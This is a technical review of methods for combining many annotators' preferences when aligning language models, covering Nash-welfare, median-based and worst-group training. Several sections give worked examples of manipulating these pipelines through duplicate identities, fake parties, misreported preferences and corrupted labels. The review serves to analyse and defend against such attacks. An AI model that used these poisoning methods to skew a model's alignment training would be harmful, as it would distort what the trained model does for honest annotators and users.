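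The mathematics carries over to groups of annotators if we replace computing power with the number of identities in a group, and the reward with the group's share of total weight. It then covers every rule based on group size, including rules that are not powers c^α. Only weights proportional to size (α = 1) satisfy all four conditions. Chen and colleagues also consider rules that may withhold part of the reward. With a stricter condition against merging, the only rules left are proportional ones in which the total payout can depend on total computing power. These rules add no new options for a Nash product, because multiplying all the exponents by the same number doesn't change which policy wins.

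Leshno and Strack similarly show in *Bitcoin* (2020) that a protocol must have the same reward scheme as Bitcoin if its miners are anonymous, have no incentive to consolidate and gain nothing from fake identities.

Both papers find that these guarantees fail if miners dislike risk. Bitcoin gives the whole reward to one randomly selected winner, so two small miners may prefer to pool their machines and share any winnings. Chen and colleagues prove that, when miners dislike risk, the only such lottery that satisfies symmetry and prevents gains from both splitting and merging is one that never pays anything. Paying each miner a fixed proportional share removes the problem. Weights in a Nash product are also fixed numbers, so aversion to a random reward does not create the same incentive to merge.

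The comparison with annotators has a more serious limit, because Chen and colleagues assume that a miner who opens more accounts has to divide the same computing power among them. An annotator can add identities without giving anything up. Weights proportional to the number of identities therefore prevent gains from regrouping but give full weight to every duplicate. To get the same protection as in mining, a developer would need to measure a group's size by something that extra accounts can't increase, such as the number of distinct people in it.

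## Nash welfare over declared parties

Giving every group equal weight works best against duplicates when the developer fixes the groups in advance. Zhong and colleagues assume fixed groups in the training method they circulated in March 2024 and revised in 2026. The developer starts with a list of declared parties, estimates each party's preferences from its own comparisons, and then looks for the policy with the highest Nash product.

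A party can be one person or a group, and several annotators may answer for a group. The method assumes that the developer knows which party each comparison came from and that parties answer honestly. It leaves others to choose the parties and their weights, and the analysis covers only equal weights.

### How the method works

Each party has its own dataset of n comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two replies and the party's choice between them. A list of d numbers, called features, describes every pair of prompt and reply. A developer could take these features from a pretrained language model. Party m's reward for a reply is

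R_m = θ_m · φ + C₀,

where φ is the list of features, θ_m is the party's list of weights on them, and C₀ is a constant that is the same for everyone. If the weights have length at most B and the features have length at most L, setting C₀ above B × L keeps every reward positive.

Estimating d weights separately for each party would take a lot of data. Zhong and colleagues therefore assume that the parties' weights vary along only r shared directions, where r is much smaller than d. For example, parties might differ only in how much they care about caution, brevity and warmth, in which case r = 3. The method then has four steps:

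1. Estimate the shared directions and each party's position along them together, by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Build a confidence set for each party, containing all the weights that remain plausible given its data.
3. For each candidate policy, calculate the lowest geometric mean of the parties' values that any plausible weights allow.
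4. Choose the policy for which this worst plausible figure is highest.

The caution in steps 3 and 4 guards against policies that look good only because the comparisons hardly tested the kind of reply they give. The analysis covers only deterministic policies, which always give the same reply to the same prompt. Such a policy can't choose at random between two opposed answers, but it can favour different parties on different prompts.

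Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by no more than a constant times

C* × √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here M is the number of parties. Because n is under the square root, quadrupling the comparisons per party halves the bound. The term with d comes from learning the shared directions, a task split among the parties, while the r² term remains however many parties there are. The logarithm of M/δ is needed for the guarantee to cover all parties at once. C* is large if any party's comparisons provide the developer with little information about the replies that the best policy would give. The utilitarian and maximin versions have the same bound, and no method can guarantee an error below a constant times C*√(r/n).

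In a simulation with 24 parties, 24 features and three shared directions, joint estimation had an average error of 0.399 with 150 comparisons per party and 0.119 with 3,000. Estimating each party separately gave errors of 0.622 and 0.225. More data therefore brings the policy closer to the best one for all the declared parties, including any that are fake.

### The two-party example

In Zhong and colleagues' example of a lost compromise, one party values replies A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. The first party chooses A over B 62% of the time and A over C 73% of the time. The second does so 38% and 27% of the time, so pooling the two parties' comparisons gives 50% for every pair.

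With separate reward functions, the Nash products of A, B and C are 0, 1/4 and 0, and the minimums are 0, 1/2 and 0, so both rules select B. The utilitarian averages are all 1/2, so even with perfect estimates the utilitarian rule ranks the compromise, B, no higher than A or C.

Adding a constant c to all rewards changes A's product to c(1 + c) and B's to (1/2 + c)². B still wins, but its lead in the geometric mean shrinks from 0.5 at c = 0 to 0.086 at c = 1 and 0.014 at c = 8.5. Estimation errors can more easily reverse a smaller lead.

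### Duplicates as extra records

If a duplicate identity answers for an existing party, its answers add records to that party's dataset but don't give the party another factor in the Nash product.

In a second simulation, Zhong and colleagues test a version of their method for preferences that no reward function can describe. This version averages the parties' preference rates, so it is closer to the utilitarian rule than to Nash. One party supplies twice as many comparisons as the other. Pooling all the records selects the larger contributor's favourite reply. Using the party labels to weight the two parties equally removes the advantage of supplying more data and selects the other party's favourite.

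Inside a party, however, the number of records still matters. Suppose honest annotators compare A and B 20 times and choose A 18 times. The estimated reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.20. If an infiltrator adds five answers for B, A wins 18 of 25 comparisons and the gap falls to 0.94. The party now appears to care much less about the choice, so its factor in the Nash product differs less between policies and the party has less influence.

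### Duplicates as new parties

If the duplicate registers as a new party instead, it gets its own factor in the product and its owner gains weight, as in the bargaining examples. The structure of the method implies that a fake party also helps determine the shared directions, and so affects the estimated rewards of every other party. Zhong and colleagues do not analyse this effect.

Suppose real parties differ in three ways, the model allows three directions, and the fake party answers according to something else, such as whether a reply mentions a certain brand. Fitting the fake party's answers may partly replace a direction that matters to only a few real parties. The estimated rewards for those few would then capture less of what distinguishes them from the other parties.

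Exact copies of a real party can make the estimates less reliable, even though they don't introduce a new direction. The error bound requires the parties' preferences to be spread reasonably evenly across the shared directions. In the simulation with 24 parties, three clusters of eight each care about a different direction. Adding 72 copies to one cluster would make its direction ten times as strong as each of the others. Copied answers also add no new evidence, although the bound treats every party as an independent source. In one of their proofs, Zhong and colleagues give all M parties the same dataset and note that this leaves only n distinct comparisons, not M × n.

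A fake party can also do damage by supplying very little data, because the bound depends on the size of the smallest dataset. If every real party supplies 3,000 comparisons and a fake one supplies 150, the bound becomes about 4.5 times as large. The smallest dataset's size also sets the width of all the confidence sets, so the method becomes more conservative about every party's preferences. A developer can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of comparisons from each party, which also makes a fake party harder to register.

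### What the added constant does

The earlier example with added constants showed that C₀ can change which policy the Nash rule selects, even though the comparisons don't determine C₀. Zhong and colleagues therefore state their guarantees for a fixed C₀. Their main simulation uses 8.5, and we can calculate the results for other values from its published reward figures.

The simulation has three equally common kinds of prompt. Each of the three clusters has a favourite reply, which gives the other two clusters negative rewards before C₀ is added. The first cluster's favourite has a slightly higher total reward than the other replies. The table assumes perfect estimates and ignores small differences between parties in the same cluster. Its last column shows how many extra parties the first cluster would have to register to get its favourite reply on every prompt.

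| C₀ | Average reward of each cluster, before adding C₀ | Extra parties needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 0.83, 0.75, 0.58 | 5 |
| 8.5 | 0.83, 0.75, 0.58 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.08, −0.42, 0.58 | 1 |
| 40 | 3.33, −0.42, −0.58 | 0 |

When C₀ is 8.5, the best policy gives each cluster its favourite on one kind of prompt. Above about 17.9, the first cluster gets its favourite on two kinds, and above about 37.9, on all three. The policy in the last row is also the utilitarian optimum. It raises the average reward across clusters only from 0.72 in the first row to 0.78, and it leaves two clusters below zero. The annotators' answers and the reward model's predictions are the same in every row.

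The logarithmic form of the Nash rule explains the pattern. When C₀ is much larger than a party's reward v, log(C₀ + v) is close to log C₀ + v/C₀, so the sum of the logarithms ranks policies almost exactly as the sum of the rewards does. A developer who wants the Nash rule to protect badly served parties should therefore keep C₀ close to its smallest permitted value, about 4.75 here.

A large constant C₀ also weakens another advantage of the Nash rule. Zhong and colleagues favour the rule partly because multiplying one party's values by a positive number doesn't change the outcome, so no party dominates just because its values are on a larger scale. But a party that exaggerates its preferences multiplies only θ_m, not C₀. Doubling θ_m turns C₀ + v into C₀ + 2v, which does change the outcome. When C₀ is large, the effect is nearly the same as doubling the party's weight, and only the limit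 B restricts how far a party can exaggerate.

Zhong and colleagues mention an alternative from bargaining theory that subtracts each party's own zero point from its value. A developer could set this zero point to the reward the party gets from the model before fine-tuning. The product would then combine the parties' gains from training, but the developer would have to estimate these starting rewards on the same scale as the other rewards.

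### What a party can gain by lying

A party can manipulate the result without duplicates by misreporting its preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who answer according to false reward weights. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by doing this, whatever the others report. In their model, every annotator is a separate party.

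They show that Zhong and colleagues' method is not strategyproof, using an example with two replies, a and b. Party 1 cares only about the first of two features and party 2 only about the second, but party 1 answers as though it disliked the second feature.

| Reply | Party 1's true reward | Party 2's true reward | Reward party 1 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

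If both parties are honest, a has a total of 1 and b has 3/4, so a wins. After party 1's lie, a's total falls to 1/2 and b's stays at 3/4, so b wins and party 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

This proof maximises the sum of rewards, although the main objective in Zhong and colleagues' work is Nash. The same lie works under the Nash rule. If both parties are honest, a's product is (1/2 + C₀)² and b's is C₀(3/4 + C₀), so a wins. After the lie, a's product is C₀(1/2 + C₀), which is smaller than b's for any positive C₀, so b wins.

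Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar lie against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that infers groups from annotators' answers and maximises the value of the worst-served group. Their proof does use the minimum, and treats each annotator as a separate group. Party 2 now cares about both features, so a is worth 1/2 to each party, while b is worth 3/4 to party 1 and 3/8 to party 2. Honest answers select a. If party 1 claims a is worth 0 to it, the minimum is 0 for a and 3/8 for b, so b wins.

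In another example, one liar makes the result much worse for almost everyone. Reply a gives the other annotators a combined reward of nearly B × L, while reply b gives them nothing. The liar gets a tiny benefit from b and claims to care intensely about a feature that only b has. When the method maximises the sum, it switches to b, and the true total falls almost to zero.

The Nash rule resists this lie when there are at least three annotators, but a slightly different lie defeats it. Suppose there are three, B × L = 1 and C₀ = 1.1, and ignore the liar's tiny real benefit. Reply a gives the two honest annotators 1/2 each. After the original lie, a's product is 1.1 × 1.6² = 2.82 and b's is 2.1 × 1.1² = 2.54, so a still wins. The liar can instead claim rewards of −0.71 for a and +0.71 for b, which stays within the same limit on the weights. The products become 1.01 and 2.19, and b wins. The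 same calculation gives b the win for any number of annotators and any permitted C₀, so a single party can still cause this kind of damage under Nash.

### The cost of making lies useless

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof method with k annotators can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof relies on Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that if a deterministic voting rule has at least three possible outcomes and nobody can gain by misreporting, one fixed voter always decides. Strategyproof random rules can only be lotteries over such dictatorships and over rules that choose between two fixed options.

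To see where 1/k comes from, suppose each annotator has a different favourite reply worth 1 and considers the others' favourites almost worthless. They all rank the same other reply second and value it at nearly 1. Choosing that reply gives a total value of almost k, but a dictator, whether fixed or drawn at random, picks their own favourite, for a total of about 1. Rules limited to two fixed options don't help, because with enough possible replies they almost always miss the shared second choice.

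Although the theorem concerns average welfare, its worst case also applies to Nash and maximin when the scale starts at zero. Everyone values the shared second choice at nearly 1, so it scores nearly 1 under all three rules. For any other policy, the minimum can't exceed the geometric mean, which can't exceed the average. Adding a large C₀ to every value makes the loss look smaller without reducing it. With ten annotators, a random dictatorship achieves 10% of the best Nash welfare in this case, but 91% if 8.5 is added to every value.

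### A median instead of a product

To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive for annotators to lie. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately and builds a confidence set around them. For each feature, it takes the median of the annotators' weights. It selects the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the confidence sets allow.

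Taking the median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five annotators give a feature the weights −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3. If the last annotator claims 300 instead of 3, the median stays at 0.5, while the average rises from 0.3 to 59.7.

With k annotators, an annotator who lies can gain at most a constant times κ√[(d + log(k/δ))/n], where κ measures how well that annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies. The gain shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The policy approaches the one with the best average welfare if the number of annotators also grows and each supplies enough data.

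These guarantees rest on strong conditions. Rewards must be linear in the features, and a policy must be able to set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The second condition fails in Zhong and colleagues' simulation, where a reply that strongly pleases one cluster has negative values on the features that the other clusters care about. When features depend on each other, a lie about one can change what the policy does about another, and the proof no longer applies. Each annotator's comparisons must also cover every policy that a lie might produce, not just the best one. The welfare result also assumes that the annotators' weights are random draws from one population, so that the median is close to the average.

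The method is also designed for the best average, so it lacks the protection that Nash welfare offers to badly served parties. Duplicate accounts can still change the result. If the annotator with weight −2 adds two identical accounts, the median falls from 0.5 to −1 and the policy reverses its treatment of that feature. A developer could try to prevent this by taking the median over declared parties, but registering more parties would then have the same effect.

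*Algorithmic Impact* sets aside the difficulty of estimating preferences and describes rules that are exactly strategyproof. One holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face, counting only which option each person prefers, not how strongly. Another, random dictatorship, follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. Both can still reward duplicates, because extra accounts bring extra votes or extra chances of being drawn. Under random dictatorship, a developer could reduce this advantage by drawing a declared group first and then one of its members.

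The same paper shows how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any group. Such a limit doesn't weaken when fake groups join, unlike a group's share of a Nash product. But a fake group would receive the same protection, and could block useful changes by claiming they harm it.

### When the strategic party is a group

Lying is harder when a party consists of many annotators. If party 1 in the first example is a group whose estimated weights are the average of its members' weights, and only some members lie, the party's apparent dislike of the second feature is weaker. Under the sum, more than half of the members must lie before b wins. Under the Nash rule, the threshold is about 66% at C₀ = 1.1 and 53% at C₀ = 8.5.

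A single member of a large group therefore can't change this result, but someone who controls most of the group's accounts can. Kleine Buening and colleagues' results then apply to the group as they would to a single annotator, where k is now the number of parties.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine groups that lie about their preferences under a different aggregation rule. The Moral Machine project asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers proposed estimating a list of preference weights for each participant and averaging the lists. Feffer and colleagues model this as a game between a majority and a minority, where the members of each group share the same preferences. Every reported list, treated as a vector, has the same length, so nobody can gain just by scaling up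 their weights.

Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of them when the two groups' lists are at right angles, and about 4% when the lists are at 170 degrees and the groups disagree about nearly everything.

When groups can lie, the majority can cancel out whatever the minority reports. Suppose the majority's true weights are (1, 0) and the minority reports (0, 1). If the majority reports roughly (0.90, −0.43), the weighted average points exactly in the majority's preferred direction, so the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority does so in any pure equilibrium, meaning a pair of definite reports that neither group wants to change. Such an equilibrium exists only when the majority is enough larger than the minority and the two groups' preferences are close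 enough.

In a summary published under the same title, Feffer (2023) argues that group members don't need to collude to produce these results, because each has their own reason to shift the average in the same direction. The argument is more plausible for an average, which every report moves slightly, than for a choice between two replies, which changes only once most of a group lies.

Duplicates are especially valuable under this rule because they can turn a minority into a majority. In a group of 100, 30 people could outnumber the other 70 by adding 41 accounts. Giving declared parties equal weight removes this advantage of size, although each party can still gain by misreporting.

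Feffer reports that taking the median of each weight separately is strategyproof for individuals but not for groups. Members of a group can gain by trading votes. Suppose three annotators decide by majority whether to include each of two features. The first badly wants feature 1 and mildly dislikes feature 2. The second badly wants feature 2 and mildly dislikes feature 1. The third dislikes both. If all three vote honestly, each feature loses by two votes to one. If the first two agree to vote for each other's favourite, both features pass and both annotators are better off.

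A person with many duplicate accounts gains nothing from trades between them, because they all serve the same preferences. When a policy can set each feature independently and the estimates are accurate, the person does best by answering honestly from every account. The advantage comes entirely from the extra accounts, so a rule that removes the incentive to lie can still leave the incentive to create duplicates.

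## Worst-group training with countries as groups

Zhong and colleagues estimate each party's rewards before choosing a policy. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, skip that step. Their method, group-robust preference optimization, trains the policy directly on comparisons and concentrates on the group whose choices it currently predicts worst. (Its acronym, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which is unrelated.)

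### The loss and the game

The method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from a reference model that the developer has already fine-tuned. For each comparison, DPO measures how far training has moved the policy towards the reply the annotator chose:

s = β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))].

Here π is the probability the policy gives to a reply, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β controls how close the policy stays to the reference model. The loss for the comparison is ln(1 + e^−s). Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so s is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. The loss falls to 0.127 at s = 2 and rises to 2.127 at s = −2.

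Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all records, so large groups count for more. Ramesh and colleagues calculate the average loss of each group separately and minimise the highest one.

Worst-group training can be treated as a game between two players. One chooses the policy and tries to lower a weighted average of the group losses. The other divides a total weight of 1 among the groups and tries to raise that average, which it does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. If the developer trains only the model's final layer, the game has an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

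The algorithm approaches this equilibrium by repeating five steps:

1. Draw a record at random from the whole dataset. A group with N_g of the N records comes up with probability N_g/N.
2. Calculate the record's loss and multiply it by N/N_g.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × scaled loss), where η is a small step size.
4. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Adjust the policy to lower the record's loss, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight times N/N_g.

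Groups with persistently high losses therefore gain weight and have more effect on the policy.

### What duplicates change

The factor N/N_g cancels the effect of group size. With five groups of 100 records each, every group comes up in one draw out of five and has a factor of 5. If someone uses duplicate identities to add 300 records to one group, that group comes up in half the draws, but its factor falls to 2. The other groups each come up in one draw out of eight, with a factor of 8. Frequency times factor is always 1, so extra records alone don't give a group more weight.

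As in Zhong and colleagues' method, the duplicate identities change the group's apparent preferences, because one person now supplies three quarters of its records. If that person's answers are harder to predict than those of the honest annotators, the group's weight will also rise.

Duplicates can also slow training for everyone. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, after T steps, the average policy's expected distance from the best achievable worst-group loss is at most proportional to √(N/(T × N_min)), where N_min is the size of the smallest group. The proof assumes conditions that hold when only the final layer is trained. In the example, N/N_min rises from 5 to 8, so the algorithm needs 60% more steps to keep the same bound. As with Zhong and colleagues' bound, a tiny new group increases the bound more. Unless the developer sets a minimum group size, adding a sixth group with a single record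 to the original five raises N/N_min from 5 to 501 and makes the bound at least ten times as large.

### Tests on simulated groups and five countries

Ramesh and colleagues first simulated two groups with 300 comparisons in total. In one scenario, the groups differed only in size, with a ratio of 20 to 80. In another, they were the same size, but one group's comparisons were harder to learn. A third scenario combined both differences. The baselines were ordinary training and a version that gives every group equal total weight.

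In the main experiments, the worst-group method had the lowest worst-group loss and reward error, averaged over 20 runs. Its advantage was large when the groups differed in both size and difficulty, but small when they differed only in size, because equal weighting already corrects for that. In other experiments that described the replies differently, a squared-loss variant overfitted and had a higher worst-group reward error than its ordinary counterpart.

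Ramesh and colleagues ran their test on a real language model with Gemma-2B and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. The five groups were Nigeria (572 records), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each question and country, they treated the most common answer as the chosen reply and a random alternative as the rejected one. After ordinary fine-tuning, they compared the squared-loss variant with its non-robust counterpart.

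Over five runs, the worst-group variant achieved a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. It gave more weight to two countries that the model predicted poorly from the start. Ramesh and colleagues present these gains in graphs, without exact figures. They tested on 10% of the data, only about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan, so a few questions could noticeably change a country's accuracy.

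The test also provides little evidence about duplicate annotators. Each record summarises a national survey rather than one person's choice, and a country where 51% chose an answer looks the same as one where 95% did.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally difficult to learn. They also warn that focusing on the worst group can reduce average performance. Their proposed compromise minimises

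(1 − χ) × average group loss + χ × highest group loss,

where χ runs from 0 to 1. They leave open how to choose χ.

### Naming the country in the prompt

Each prompt in the Gemma test began with "Opinion of people in", followed by the name of the country and the question, so the model could give one answer for Japan and another for Nigeria. The rules in the earlier examples had to choose one policy for everybody, so two people with opposite preferences had to share the probability between answers A and B. If the prompt names the person's group, the policy can always answer A to the person who prefers A and B to the person who prefers B.

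*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses the same two-answer example to show that giving the policy the user's group as an input raises the average value from 1/2 to 1.

Ramesh and colleagues also consider a policy that maximises the worst group's reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They prove that if the policy can take any form, the solution is the same as under the ordinary, non-robust objective, because the best answer for one group doesn't restrict the answer for another. Groups compete only when the model can't fit them all at once, for example because it has too few adjustable parameters or too little training time.

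This separation limits the damage duplicates can do. Duplicates that infiltrate the India group would mainly change answers to prompts that name India, although they could affect other countries through the shared parameters and group weights. The model learns what to say about each country's opinion, but this doesn't determine how it should answer someone whose country the prompt doesn't mention, so a developer who needs one answer for everyone still has to combine the groups.

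### Inconsistent answers attract weight

The loss measures how well the model predicts a group's answers, not how well the policy serves the group. Inconsistent answers are hard to predict, so worst-group training gives more weight to a group that answers inconsistently, even if its members would be happy with either reply.

Suppose one group chooses between A and B by tossing coins. Let s now measure how far training has moved the policy towards A. The coin-tossing group's average loss is lowest at s = 0, where it is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A group that chooses A 90% of the time reaches its lowest average loss, 0.325, at s = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Training can therefore lower the consistent group's loss but not the coin-tossing group's, unless the model memorises individual answers.

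All groups start at a loss of 0.693. If one group consists of pure coin-tossers, the highest loss can't fall below this however much the other groups improve, so the untrained policy is already optimal by the worst-group standard. In practice, the algorithm starts with equal weights and trains on every group for a while. Suppose four consistent groups have reached a loss of 0.325 and the step size η is 0.01. Over the next 1,000 steps, the coin-tossers' weight relative to each of the other groups would grow by a factor of about 40. If the weights were equal before those steps, the coin-tossers would end up with 91% of the total.

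The squared loss in the Gemma test has the same weakness. With the published setting of β = 0.01, every group starts with a loss of 2,500. A group that chooses at random can't go below that, while a group that is 90% consistent can reach 900.

If the developer leaves the group's name out of the prompt, a few accounts can do more damage under this rule than under ordinary pooling. Suppose five groups have 100 annotators each and 90% of each group prefers A. An attacker adds 80 identities to one group, all choosing B. That group is now evenly split, so its loss is lowest at s = 0 and is the highest of any group's when s is positive. The worst-group rule therefore settles at s = 0, which expresses no preference between A and B, even though 90% of the honest annotators prefer A. With pooled comparisons, the same 80 accounts would only lower A's share from 90% to 78%.

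### Tests with corrupted labels

Ramesh and colleagues adapted their method from group distributionally robust optimization (Group-DRO), a general technique for training on the group with the highest loss. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) tested Group-DRO on three simulated groups, two with 450 examples and one with 100. They reversed 20% of the training labels in one of the larger groups. Group-DRO then trained only on that group, because its loss stayed highest.

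The alternative to Group-DRO trains on the group whose update most reduces the average loss across all groups. Its worst-group loss on clean test data was 0.25, compared with 0.35 for Group-DRO. Group-DRO's learned parameters also varied about six times as much between runs. A similar test on images of handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

Another of their experiments is relevant to splitting. Three groups followed slightly different rules, and the middle group's rule was the best compromise. Two groups had 499 examples each, and the third, an outer group, had two. Group-DRO divided its weight equally between the outer groups, so two examples out of 1,000 received half the weight. Its worst-group loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the alternative. An attacker who can register a small group with unusual answers might gain similar influence.

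The same danger arises without labelled groups. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied robust training methods that concentrate on the records with the highest losses. On a dataset of 5,049 criminal defendants, these methods were unstable and less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst-served demographic group. They became stable when Zhai and colleagues removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst. Reversing 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ordinary training but made the robust methods much worse again.

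In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) found a similar conflict between fairness and security in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. They compared an ordinary shared model, a fair method that gives more weight to devices with high losses, a separate model for each device, and their own compromise, Ditto, which gives each device its own model but penalises that model for moving too far from the shared one.

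The table shows average accuracy on honest devices in a task that involved classifying pictures of clothing. The corrupted devices trained on random labels.

| Corrupted devices | Ordinary shared model | Fair shared model | Separate models | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 89.7% | 75.1% | 87.4% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 63.7% | 87.6% | 93.7% |
| 80% | 75.3% | 54.7% | 87.9% | 90.7% |

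With clean data, the fair method was almost as accurate as the ordinary model. When a fifth of the devices had random labels, the fair method lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy and the ordinary model lost one. The separate models were almost unaffected, because one device's bad data could not reach another's model. Naming the group in a prompt may offer some of this protection, but the groups still share a single language model.

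These experiments are close analogues, but none trains a language model on preferences while deliberately corrupting one group. The more recent *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Ramesh and colleagues' method among the applications of Group-DRO and still treats the weakness as unresolved, noting that outliers tend to dominate the worst case in this kind of training.

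Real preference data also vary enough in quality for the problem to matter. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each annotator in two public datasets. In MultiPref, the average was 0.646 and most scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8, but a long tail of annotators scored below 0.4. In HelpSteer2, scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. Averaging over a large group would even out many of these differences, but a small group with several unreliable members, or one that an attacker has infiltrated, could still have a much higher loss than the others.

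### Limiting a noisy group's influence

The compromise with parameter χ caps the weight any one group can receive. With five groups and χ = 1/2, the worst group receives at most 60% of the weight, and each of the others receives at least 10%. Cao (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, allows a related penalty for moving the group weights away from equality. Cao proves that an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best worst-group result despite arbitrary label noise, but only for a single artificial neuron.

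Another approach is to measure each group's regret, which is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve for that group. A group that chooses by coin toss has zero regret at s = 0, because no model could predict its choices better.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the idea with two sources of numbers. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 0.5. A developer must choose 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate for both sources, and the loss is the average squared error.

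| Estimate | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the highest loss selects 0.6, which slightly improves the estimate for the noisy source but makes it much worse for the other source. Minimising the highest regret instead selects 0.3, halfway between the two true averages.

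Regret isn't always the better measure. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model has a loss of 0.5 on the first source and 0.9 on the second, while another has just over 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The regret rule chooses the first model because it does very slightly better on the first source, where both models have high regret. Agarwal and Zhang say the second model is arguably the right choice. In tests on celebrity photographs, *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) found that a faster regret-based method did slightly worse than Group-DRO on clean data but better when groups had different amounts of noise.

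Suppose four honest groups choose A 90% of the time and the model must use one policy for all groups. The table shows the probability that a policy trained under these rules would assign to an annotator choosing A, depending on what a fifth group does. The figures are calculated from the DPO loss.

| Training rule | Fifth group tosses coins | Fifth group chooses B 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the group losses | 82% | 74% |
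| Highest group loss | 50% | 50% |
| Half average, half highest (χ = 1/2) | 66% | 50% |
| Highest group regret | 72% | 50% |

The χ compromise and the regret rule help against noise, but neither helps here against a group that consistently opposes the others. No rule based only on answers can distinguish an attacker of this kind from a genuine minority with different preferences, the kind of group that worst-group training is usually meant to protect.

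Discarding high-loss records raises the same problem. *DORO* proposes ignoring a chosen fraction of the records at each training step, starting with those that have the highest losses. This can remove random or malicious answers, but it may also remove a small group's honest answers, which can have high losses when the model has learned mostly from others. Li and colleagues similarly note that defences in federated learning that filter out unusual updates can also remove rare but informative ones.

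Piratla and colleagues' rule has a different weakness if attackers can register groups. It favours the group whose update helps the most groups overall, so several fake groups with the same answers would appear to help each other. Attackers could then regain the advantage of duplication by adding fake groups instead of fake identities.

### Do recorded attributes identify people with similar preferences?

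Worst-group training can protect people with unusual preferences only if the developer's groups keep them reasonably close together. Brodkey and colleagues make this precise for policies that take a user's groups as input. They measure a policy by its distortion, the value a group could get from its own best single policy divided by the value it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group gets as much value as it would from that best policy.

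Their method approaches a distortion of 1 for groups whose members nearly all share a favourite reply. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, using it can't improve on the best guarantee available without groups. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average worst-group distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. Worst-group distortion compares each group's result with the best result for that group, whereas Ramesh and colleagues' objective uses the group with the highest loss. The experiment did not test deliberate noise.

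Demographic attributes are easy to collect, but they are less informative about individuals than group averages may suggest. Inferring what individuals are like from their group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, provide evidence on both group averages and disagreement within groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five AI responses on gender-related topics for five qualities.

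| Comparison | Quality | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | Men 18% lower |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | Men 20.9% lower |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | Conservatives 27.9% higher |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | Conservatives 27% higher |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | Black participants 58% higher |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants 44% higher |
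| Ages 51–60 and younger participants | Helpfulness | Older participants 40.6% lower |

These are the significant results among 20 combinations of four attributes and five qualities. The percentages come from a statistical model of the ratings and don't measure the share of disagreement that demographics explain. Participants gave different ratings to the same response in about 85% of cases.

Agreement within groups was also low. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 for women and for men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. So although gender shifts the average rating, two women may still disagree considerably about a particular response.

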